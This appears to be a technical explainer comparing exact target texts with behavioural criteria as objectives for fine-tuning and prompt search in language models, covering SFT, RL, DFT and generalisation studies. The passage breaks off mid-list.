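# Exact Target Texts and Behavioural Criteria as Training and Search Objectives in AI Alignment

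## Two ways to say what a model should do

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To change its behaviour, developers need an objective, which is a quantity that training can raise by changing the model's parameters or that a search can raise by changing the prompt. Much of the practical work in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, consists of choosing such objectives. An objective can specify the exact text to produce or set a condition that many texts would meet. Some researchers suspect that exact texts encourage rote learning, in which a model learns the wording of its examples without learning the behaviour they illustrate.

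In one arithmetic puzzle, the model must write an expression that uses each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 once and equals 24. A trainer could pick one solution, (1 + 2 + 3) × 4, and train the model to write exactly that. Alternatively, the trainer could accept any expression that works, including 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 3) × (2 + 4).

In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an output, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that output. Training towards one chosen text $y^{\ast}$ means maximizing

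$$\log p_\theta(y^{\ast} \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y^{\ast}_t \mid x, y^{\ast}_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text, so every token contributes a term of its own. Such a text is a *literal target*: a specific text whose probability the objective raises, or which the output must match exactly. Accepting anything that works means maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)],$$

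the average score $R$ over outputs that the model itself produces. In the puzzle, $R$ is 1 for a valid expression and 0 for everything else. The condition behind $R$ is a *behavioural criterion*: a condition on the output that a program, a person or a model can check and that many different texts can meet. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, set out both objectives in nearly this notation, and one of their test tasks is a card-game version of the same puzzle.

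### The scale between one string and a learned score

When the score is simply pass or fail, its average equals the probability that the output lands somewhere in the set $A$ of accepted texts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{y \in A} p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Shrink $A$ to a single text and the sum becomes $p_\theta(y^{\ast} \mid x)$, which is highest exactly where its logarithm is highest. A literal target is therefore the narrowest possible behavioural criterion. (The logarithm does matter once there are many prompts, because it gives more weight to those on which the model rarely succeeds.)

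The link also holds for training methods. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites training on stored responses as training on a reward. That reward is zero unless the output equals the stored response, and it grows as the model's current probability for that response shrinks. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, expressing pass-or-fail reward training as fitting the model to its own successful outputs. The variant it builds on maximizes the logarithm of the success probability, which is identical to the literal objective above when only one text is accepted.

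Some cases fall between these extremes. A trainer can accept a short list of strings, such as "United States" and "USA". A program can also convert outputs to a common form before comparing them, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same answer. Both methods still rely on a *reference answer*, the answer stored in the dataset as correct for that prompt. A program that checks the puzzle doesn't need one, because it confirms that each number appears once and then evaluates the expression. Any program or model that decides whether an output is correct is called a *verifier*.

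Other conditions are stated only in ordinary language. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, and a *judge model* is a language model that scores outputs against it. The least explicit case is a learned reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of responses and gives each text a score. It has no written condition, and its scores rank texts without dividing them into accepted and rejected.

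Real objectives often sit at two places on this scale at once. A reward for mathematics may compare the last line of a solution with a stored answer and ignore the working above it. This objective specifies a few characters almost exactly and leaves the rest open. A judge can also be scored against a fixed string. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) phrase a rubric as a question, such as why veins appear blue, with a stored answer, "due to deoxygenated blood". The score is the probability that a judge model gives that exact answer after reading the response, which can itself take any wording.

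### Where the target enters each method

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with written responses. At each position in a response, the model sees the prompt and the stored text so far, and training raises the probability of the next stored token. According to RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter on the method, this is the same loss as in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), except that trainers leave out the prompt's tokens so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. Training compares the model's predictions with the exact stored text at every token of the response, so a correct paraphrase gets no credit. If a dataset has several responses to the same prompt, the model spreads its probability over all of them, but each is still a literal target.

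SFT can also use a behavioural criterion to select its target texts. In rejection sampling, a model writes many attempts, a verifier discards the failures, and SFT uses the rest as training data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built datasets this way in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, sampling up to 128 attempts per mathematics question and keeping one correct attempt where they found any.

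*Reinforcement learning* (RL) has the model produce the text. For each prompt it samples several complete outputs, known as *rollouts*, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

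Suppose two of eight rollouts solve the puzzle. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many implementations also penalise drift from the starting model, using KL divergence to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. The criterion affects training only through the reward, so no stored solution is needed, but the model must already succeed some of the time.

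*Preference learning* works from comparisons. A person or a judge model sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. In the standard approach that the RLHF Book describes, a reward model $r$ learns to predict these choices through

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. RL then trains the language model to score well on $r$. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Preference learning is hard to place on the scale. The data contain particular texts, as in SFT, yet the objective concerns only the gap between them, and a model could satisfy it while writing neither.

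*Prompt search* varies $x$ and keeps the model's parameters fixed. Li and colleagues define two versions. String elicitation searches for the prompt that maximizes the probability of one given output, and rubric elicitation searches for a prompt whose response satisfies a description. They train a second model to write the prompts, and their objective also rewards variety and fluent language, because a search for an exact string can otherwise settle on "Repeat after me" followed by the string. Developers also use prompt search to find instructions that improve a model's score on a set of example tasks. In every case the target only guides the search and the model being prompted never changes, so only the prompt, or the model that writes the prompts, can overfit.

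### Overfitting, new cases and lost abilities

Overfitting means that results on the training examples keep improving while results on fresh examples of the same kind stall or get worse. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) generalization is a harder test because it requires success on cases that differ from the training data in a way that matters. Lin and colleagues, for example, train on card puzzles in which the jack, queen and king always count as 10. Some of their tests change the rule so that all three count as 5 or as 7. Others keep the rule but make the puzzles harder by using five cards instead of four, or numbers from 14 to 19, which never appear in training. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other, since following a changed rule and solving a harder sum are different skills.

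The label "OOD" is also used in another, confusing way. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) applies it to general abilities that the model acquired in pretraining and that fine-tuning did not target. A drop in these abilities is forgetting. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a more exact term, "support attrition", for cases where the probability of a pattern of behaviour falls from above a set threshold before training to below it afterwards.

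Failure on new cases and loss of old abilities require different measurements. To show forgetting, an experimenter needs a score from before the fine-tuning, because a model that fails five-card puzzles may never have been able to solve them. Some test suites mix the two. Hou and colleagues train on mathematics and test on twelve other tasks, including science questions and action planning. The starting model can already do part of this, so a change in its score combines any gains carried over from mathematics with any losses caused by the training.

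### What usually changes along with the target

A typical experiment compares SFT on solutions from another source with RL on the model's own attempts. The two runs differ in the form of the target, but also in at least four other ways.

One distinction is who wrote the training text. *On-policy* data come from a current or recent version of the model being trained, and *off-policy* data come from any other source. SFT is usually off-policy and RL usually on-policy, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the source of the data often matters more than the algebraic form of the loss. Neither pairing is necessary. SFT can use the model's own filtered outputs, and the training rule of Song and colleagues can also fit the successful outputs of a different model.

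The data can also differ in how varied the prompts and solutions are. An SFT dataset may repeat one instruction template thousands of times, so the model can produce the targets without using it. To test this, Lin and colleagues replaced the words for the four directions in a box-pushing puzzle with random words, new ones in each example. Hou and colleagues note that RL in their set-up generated eight solutions, or rollouts, per question, while SFT used one. They tried several ways of evening this out. Taking one correct rollout for each question that the RL run solved gives about 10,000 examples, matching the number of correct rollouts gives about 39,000, and matching all rollouts gives about 138,000. Any of these could be described as "the same data", but some 98,000 texts in the largest set end in a wrong answer, and SFT uses them as targets like the rest.

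*Chain of thought* (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can also confound comparisons of SFT and RL. An SFT dataset may contain only answers, while a model under RL can reason first, so if the RL model does better, the reasoning may be why. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) controls for this by comparing training with and without a chain of thought on the same questions and answers. This comparison is easy to get wrong. In the box-pushing task of Lin and colleagues, a search algorithm supplied the bare answers, but the examples with reasoning came from a language model already trained with RL on the task, so the two datasets differed in their source as well as in whether they included reasoning.

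The last factor is how much feedback each example carries. *LoRA Without Regret*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised learning supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while common RL methods supply a roughly constant amount per rollout. If each rollout is graded pass or fail, a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if both outcomes are equally likely. But more information isn't necessarily more useful. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting tokens has little to do with it. This argument is plausible but openly speculative, and it assumes that the reward measures the right thing.

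Training can provide dense feedback without a stored target text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model grades every token. This combines the on-policy text of RL with the dense feedback of SFT.

A fair test of the target's form would hold all four factors fixed. Both runs would use the same prompts and equally varied solutions from the same author, with reasoning in both or in neither and similar amounts of feedback. Only the objective would differ, with one run training the model to produce a given text and the other scoring its output. This is difficult to arrange. For instance, an SFT run on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers starts on-policy, but the data become steadily more off-policy as the model changes, unless the trainer keeps collecting new answers.

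## How each kind of target changes a model's probabilities

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives one of three correct answers, A, "Canberra", with probability 0.5; B, "It's Canberra", with probability 0.3; and C, "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with probability 0.1; or the wrong answer W, "Sydney", with probability 0.1. The reference answer in the dataset is C. A model that always wrote C would get a perfect score under both SFT and RL with a correctness check, but the two kinds of training change the probabilities differently. SFT raises the probability of C, while RL raises the combined probability of A, B and C.

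### One training step

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The options are really tokens, but it is simpler here to treat each whole answer as one option. Training moves the logits along the gradient of the objective. For SFT the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_C}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = C] - p_i,$$

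where the bracket term is 1 for C and 0 for the other answers. For A, B, C and W this gives −0.5, −0.3, +0.9 and −0.1. The step pushes down A, which is correct, five times as hard as W, which is wrong, simply because A started out five times as likely.

For RL, let $R_i$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $S$ be the total probability of a correct answer, here 0.9. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(R_i - S),$$

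which gives +0.05, +0.03, +0.01 and −0.09. Only W goes down.

The table shows one SFT step and one reward step. The SFT gradient is ten times as long as the reward gradient in this example, so the reward step uses a learning rate of 10 and the SFT step a learning rate of 1 to make the two steps equally long.

| Answer | Start | SFT gradient | After SFT step | Reward gradient | After reward step |
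|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.500 | −0.50 | 0.352 | +0.05 | 0.597 |
| B (correct) | 0.300 | −0.30 | 0.258 | +0.03 | 0.293 |
| C (correct, reference) | 0.100 | +0.90 | 0.285 | +0.01 | 0.080 |
| W (wrong) | 0.100 | −0.10 | 0.105 | −0.09 | 0.029 |

The SFT step makes the wrong answer, W, slightly more likely, so the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.900 to 0.895. The step lowers W's logit, but it lowers those of A and B by more, so W gains some of the probability they lose. This is temporary, since repeated steps drive the probabilities of W, A and B towards zero. The reward step cuts W's probability by about 70%, but it also makes C less likely, because the largest logit increase goes to the answer that was already most likely.

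### Where training ends

KL divergence shows how far each kind of training takes the model. For a new distribution $q$ and a starting distribution $p$,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

If SFT runs until the model always writes C, the distance is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. A model that never writes W and keeps A, B and C in their original proportions of 5 to 3 to 1 has a distance of only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, in general, sampling from a model and discarding the failures gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's own.

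The distance of 2.30 comes from this particular reference. If the dataset had stored A, always writing the reference would lie at ln 2 = 0.69. The distance is the negative logarithm of the reference's starting probability, which is also the SFT loss before any training. A literal target therefore moves the model a long way only when the model was unlikely to write that text. (KL divergence isn't symmetric. Measured in the other direction, from the starting model to the new one, both end points are infinitely far away, because they give W a probability of zero.)

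It is less clear whether RL reaches the nearest end point. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training (the family of RL methods that includes GRPO) converges to the closest all-correct distribution that the model can represent. They treat each update as a full projection, which discards the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in proportion to one another. The table shows that ordinary gradient steps don't do this, since A gained probability while C lost it.

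Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that GRPO can concentrate a model's probability on one of several correct answers. The correctness reward doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability among correct answers. But GRPO samples likely answers more often, so they receive more of the updates, and the gap between two correct answers grows faster the wider it already is. In a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three correct answers started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1. Within 300 steps, nearly all the probability on correct answers had moved to the most likely one. When the three started out equally likely, all five runs still collapsed onto one answer, though which one varied from run to run.

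By this mechanism, the model in the Canberra example would drift towards producing A alone. That is much closer to the model's starting probabilities than producing C alone, but no more varied. A behavioural criterion permits many answers but does not reward the model for continuing to produce all of them. Lochab and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the penalty raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 64 attempts from 68.4% to 73.2%, but barely changed its single-attempt accuracy.

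### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Researchers often describe the contrast between SFT and RL in terms of the direction of the KL divergence. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, set out the standard derivation. The SFT loss equals KL(target ‖ model), the *forward* KL divergence, plus a constant that training cannot change. The target here is the distribution of texts in the data. RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model maximizes

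$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Up to a constant, this equals $-\beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{\ast})$, the *reverse* KL divergence from a different target:

$$\pi^{\ast}(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ in the example, the probability of every correct answer is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. W falls to 1.5%, and A, B and C stay in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1. So SFT aims at the dataset, while RL aims at a reweighted copy of the model it started from. This difference is arguably larger than the difference in the direction of the divergence.

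This target also helps explain why RL narrows the range of answers. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability if training includes every correct answer. In practice, training includes only sampled answers, and more probable answers are more likely to be sampled.

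Forward KL weights each mismatch by the target's probability, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something common in the target. This behaviour is usually called mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Reverse KL weights mismatches by the model's own probability, so it penalizes the model for producing outputs that are rare in the target but penalizes it little for missing some of the target's peaks. This makes it mode-seeking. Both are minimized when the model matches the target exactly, so the choice between them matters when the model can't do that or when training stops early.

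Chen and colleagues used simple bell curves to test whether forward or reverse KL better preserves old abilities, with one peak standing for old knowledge and another for a new task. When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved slightly more, as its wider coverage would suggest. By the time the overlap with the new peak had grown by 0.9, forward KL had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak, and reverse KL had lost 0.70. When the model had two bell curves, reverse KL preserved more. It moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old peak largely intact, while forward KL drew probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The two-curve model is probably the better analogy for a language model, which already does many things at once, but it is still only an analogy.

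### SFT written as a policy gradient

The rewriting of SFT as reward training, mentioned earlier, takes only three lines in the form given by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Write the SFT gradient as a sum over all possible outputs in which only the reference counts, then multiply and divide by the model's probability:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{\ast} \mid x) &= \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^{\ast}]\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \\
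&= \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^{\ast}]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^{\ast}]\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

A policy gradient has the form $\mathbb{E}[R\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta]$. SFT fits this form if the exact reference earns a reward of 1, every other output earns 0, and the reward is multiplied by a weight of $1/p_\theta(y^{\ast} \mid x)$. In the example, the model writes C with probability 0.1, so the weight is 10 when C is the reference. If A were the reference, the weight would be 2, because the model writes A with probability 0.5.

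Wu and colleagues blame this weight for much of SFT's poor generalization, because it is largest for the texts that the model finds least likely. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the weight by multiplying the loss by the model's current probability for the reference, treated as a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\text{sg}\big[p_\theta(y^{\ast} \mid x)\big]\, \log p_\theta(y^{\ast} \mid x).$$

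The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds that factor constant during differentiation. The gradient then reduces to that of $p_\theta(y^{\ast} \mid x)$ itself, so DFT maximizes the probability of the reference instead of its logarithm.

The identity is exact, but the diagnosis based on it is weaker. For C, DFT gives −0.05, −0.03, +0.09 and −0.01, which is the SFT gradient divided by ten, so it still pushes A down five times as hard as W. DFT changes how much an example counts, but the target is still the exact text. The SFT gradient also does not grow without limit for unlikely texts, as a weight of $1/p$ suggests it would, because the push on the reference's logit is $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeats the concern, describing a variance that grows without limit as the reference's probability approaches zero. But that variance would arise only if a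 trainer waited for the model to sample the reference, and SFT supplies the reference every time.

DFT changes the balance between likely and unlikely targets. Its push is $p(1-p)$, so a target with probability 0.5 gets half the push it would get under SFT, and one with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth. This matters most at the level of tokens, where the practical version of DFT applies its weights. Weighting whole solutions by their probability left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.75% average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, no better than the 15.92% it had before training, because the probability of a long text is minuscule. Weighting each token separately raised accuracy to 31.58%. The derivation concerns whole answers, so it can't fully explain why the method works only token by token.

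The results themselves are strong. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and measured average accuracy (%) on the same benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

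SFT sometimes lowered scores on the hardest problems. The 1.5B Qwen model's OlympiadBench score fell from 15.88% to 12.63% after SFT but rose to 27.08% after DFT. The same model averaged 35.43% after DFT on about 140,000 of its own correct solutions, compared with 23.97% after ordinary SFT on self-generated correct solutions and 32.00% after GRPO. Better data also helped. With solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, SFT reached 29.16%, a gain of 11 points with no change to the loss, and DFT reached 38.19%, though these runs also made three passes over the data.

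### When down-weighting unlikely tokens helps

The Canberra example suggests why DFT can help. Suppose C is improbable almost entirely because of its opening word. After "The capital of Australia is", "Canberra" is close to certain. SFT then mostly pushes the model to open with "The", which has nothing to do with geography. DFT cuts that push from 0.9 to 0.09. This fits what Wu and colleagues saw in their trained models, where the tokens left with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

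But a low probability can also mean that the model hasn't learned a fact. If it had learned that Australia's capital was Sydney, "Canberra" would be the unlikely token, and DFT would also give it little weight. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, measure this trade-off across subjects, using a loss essentially equivalent to DFT. As a rough gauge of prior knowledge, they use the average probability a model gives the training tokens before fine-tuning. In mathematics, where this average was about 0.8, the DFT-style loss clearly outperformed ordinary SFT. In medicine, where it was about 0.5, the two performed roughly equally. The average was only about 0.01 for puzzles that use large letters drawn with keyboard characters. Qwen2.5-7B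 solved 35.2% of these puzzles exactly after ordinary SFT and none after training with the DFT-style loss. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that, in a controlled synthetic task, DFT has a smaller gap between training and test performance but limited capacity to fit highly complex data.

Li, Qiu and colleagues also ran a control in mathematics. They kept the ordinary logarithmic loss but skipped every token whose probability was below 0.2, so the model still trained on exact text, but on less of it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this averaged 38.16%, slightly better than the DFT-style loss at 36.51% and far above standard SFT at 22.67%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training less on unlikely tokens, whatever the form of the loss. Copying every token of somebody else's solution seems harmful in a subject that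 the model already knows well.

DFT also reduces variety. Suppose the dataset contains the Canberra question many times, with C as the reference in 60% of cases and A in 40%. SFT trains the model towards writing C 60% of the time and A 40%. DFT maximizes $0.6\,p_C + 0.4\,p_A$, which is highest when the model always writes C. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for individual tokens. If each round of training reaches its optimum, DFT ends with all probability on the most common next token in the data. The effect reinforces itself, and *PriFT* (2026) gives a training example in which DFT quickly pushed the probabilities of many likelier tokens towards 1 while those of unlikely tokens stayed near 0.

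DFT's drawback appears when a model gets several attempts at each problem. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 solutions. DFT averaged 35.93% and SFT 33.86%, a much smaller lead than Wu and colleagues found with ten times as much data and a higher learning rate. With eight attempts per problem, SFT solved 57.54% of problems at least once, DFT 49.81%, and the starting model 61.08%. Taking the training-loss weights from a frozen copy of the starting model, as *PriFT* does, avoids much of this decline. In the same comparison, *PriFT* averaged 38.68% and solved 59.80% with eight attempts.

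### What the example leaves out

The example has only one reference for its prompt. When there are several, SFT spreads the probability over all of them. Suppose the references are the model's own answers with the wrong ones removed, so that A, B and C appear in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1. The average SFT gradient is then +0.056 for A, +0.033 for B, +0.011 for C and −0.1 for the wrong answer, which is the reward gradient divided by 0.9. On the first step, SFT on these texts therefore moves the model in the same direction as RL with a correctness check. If training continues on this fixed set, SFT should settle at the nearest all-correct distribution, which has a KL divergence of 0.105 from the original model, whereas GRPO would drift towards A.

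Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed part of this with a small image classifier that had to label digits as odd or even and could answer with any digit of the right parity. SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model preserved an earlier skill better than RL did. So correct answers lose probability because the set of references is narrow or foreign to the model, and the logarithmic loss alone doesn't cause this. In language models, however, Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own filtered answers still weakened its other abilities more than RL did.

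The example also gives every answer its own logit, whereas a real model computes all its logits from shared parameters. Training on C changes how the model answers questions about other capitals, and it may change unrelated answers too. Shared parameters are why fine-tuning can damage old skills and also why SFT generalizes at all. If one reference begins "The capital of Australia is" and another "It's Lima", their effects on wording partly cancel across the dataset, but training still favours the right city for each question. If every reference uses the same template, the effects on wording don't cancel, and the model learns the template too. The arithmetic for one prompt therefore can't predict how a model trained on thousands of prompts will behave on new ones.

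The reward gradient above is an average over all possible outputs, but real RL estimates it from a handful of samples. With eight rollouts, there is a 43% chance that C never appears. W is equally likely to be absent, and GRPO then has nothing to learn from. A correct answer with probability 0.001 appears in fewer than one group in a hundred, and it tends to lose probability whenever the answers that do appear are reinforced. SFT doesn't have this limit, because its push on an answer that rare is 0.999 even if the model would never have written it. For example, none of the four models that Li, Qiu and colleagues tested could solve any of the letter-drawing puzzles before training, so a reward for exact solutions would have had almost nothing to reinforce.

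## Copying reference solutions compared with rewarding correct ones

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained the same model both ways and tested it on problems that differed from the training set. The title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan, and several later studies tried to explain or overturn the result.

### Changing the rules after training

The model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, takes text and images as input. Its first task was the card version of the 24 puzzle. The jack, queen and king always counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. The second task used V-IRL, a simulator of real city streets in which the model follows written directions past a series of landmarks. The allowed moves were compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative directions such as "slightly left" in testing. Each task had a text version and an image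 version. The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model could have adapted by following it.

Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT so that its answers had a usable format. They then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute for each. The table shows success rates (%) under the changed rules. For navigation, these are rates for individual steps rather than whole routes.

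| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The losses from SFT are more striking than the gains from RL. In the text card game, RL added only 3.5 points, and the model still failed 85% of the time under the new rule. In text navigation, the model handled the new rule well before SFT but made almost no correct moves afterwards.

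RL did much better than SFT when the rule stayed the same and only the pictures changed. When the model trained on black suits, its success on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. When it trained on navigation routes in New York, its success in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT. In the image card game, however, SFT never matched RL even on the training version, despite ten extra runs with different settings, so that comparison is weak evidence about generalization. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens in each target and neglected the few that name the cards. Rewarding correct equations makes this less likely, because a misread card usually makes the equation wrong.

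RL also had an advantage unrelated to the form of the target. After each attempt, a verifier returned a message and the model could try again with its earlier attempts in view. RL improved success under the new card rule by 5.99 points with ten such rounds, but by only 0.48 points with one round and the same compute. Most of the RL gain on this task therefore seems to depend on repeated attempts with feedback.

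RL also depended on the initial SFT. When the researchers skipped it, every RL run on the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer. When they started RL from a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept using the old card values.

### A single frozen prompt

Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In their first SFT runs, they trained the models on bare answers, and the models did well under the training instructions. Under changed instructions, success typically rose briefly and then fell to near zero. In Sokoban, for example, a model trained to answer "up" or "left" scored zero when instructed to use numbers or letters instead.

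Their explanation is that every training example contained the same instructions, so the instructions couldn't help the model tell one target from another. A model could fit this data perfectly either by always counting a jack as 10 or by using whatever value the prompt states, but only the second method works after the rule changes.

To check this, they built "fake environments", in which the prompt contains the new instructions but the scoring still follows the old ones. If the prompt says that 1 means up, the scorer accepts only "up". A model that ignores the new instructions should do well, and one that obeys them should score zero. In the fake version of Sokoban, Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, close to their scores of 98% and 92% on the ordinary puzzle. Llama scored 68% on the fake card game and 71% on the real one. These models could still solve the problems, but they followed the old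 instructions.

The frozen prompt explains three of the four combinations of model and task, but not Qwen's result on the card game. Qwen scored only 1% on the fake version, so it can't have still been using the old values, yet it scored no more than 25% when the face cards counted as 5 or 7.

The researchers' remedy was to vary the instructions during training. They used the random direction words in Sokoban and several sets of card values in the card game, such as all face cards counting as 8, or the three face cards counting as 7, 8 and 9. The loss function stayed the same, and each target was still one exact string. They also tried training on reasoning before the answer. The table shows Llama's success rate on the card game, in percent.

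| Training | Old rule | J, Q, K all 7 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 68 |
| The same, varied prompts | 82 | 72 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 96 | 93 | 86 | 18 | 0 |
| The same, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 83 | 76 | 37 | 0 |

Varied prompts solved the problem when the new values were familiar numbers. They barely helped with the rule Chu and colleagues used, in which the face cards become 11, 12 and 13. That rule also requires arithmetic with card values that never appeared in training, and a model that must write the finished expression at once can't search for one first. Training on examples with reasoning raised success on that rule to 86%, even with a frozen prompt. So the frozen prompt explains why models ignored the rule, but varying the prompt isn't enough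 to pass the original test.

The relative effects of varied prompts and reasoning were different in Sokoban. Varied prompts raised Qwen's score from 0% to 89% when numbers stood for moves. Reasoning alone reached 80% with numbers but only 22% with arbitrary symbols, such as "&" for down. Combining the two gave 98% with numbers and 100% with symbols. On the hardest boards, which were larger and had two boxes, the combination scored 40%, compared with 19% for answers without reasoning and 10% for RL.

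The researchers also tried penalizing SFT for moving away from the starting model. This recovered some ability to follow new instructions. The strongest penalty on parameter changes raised Llama's success with numbered moves from 0% to 62% but cut its success on the ordinary puzzle from 92% to 77%.

The evidence for the comparison with RL is weaker than the evidence that the repair works. An RL-trained model wrote the examples with reasoning, so the best SFT runs were partly copying what RL had produced. In Sokoban, the reward gave full marks only for the exact move that a search algorithm had chosen, and counted other moves as wrong even if they also solved the puzzle. The RL run was therefore also trained to match a reference answer. Llama's RL run reached only 43% even on the ordinary puzzle, which suggests that training had gone badly. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint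 by its average score on the reported tests, including those for new rules. Their results show that SFT on exact texts can generalise to a changed rule, but they don't establish that it beats a well-designed reward.

### How far learning travels from one example

Test problems can lie at different distances from the training data, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured that distance in steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems, which they call seeds, and tested it on five sets of 64:

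- the seeds themselves, with solutions in Python;
- the same problems, with solutions in C++;
- the same problems retold, with a new story but the same inputs, outputs and tests;
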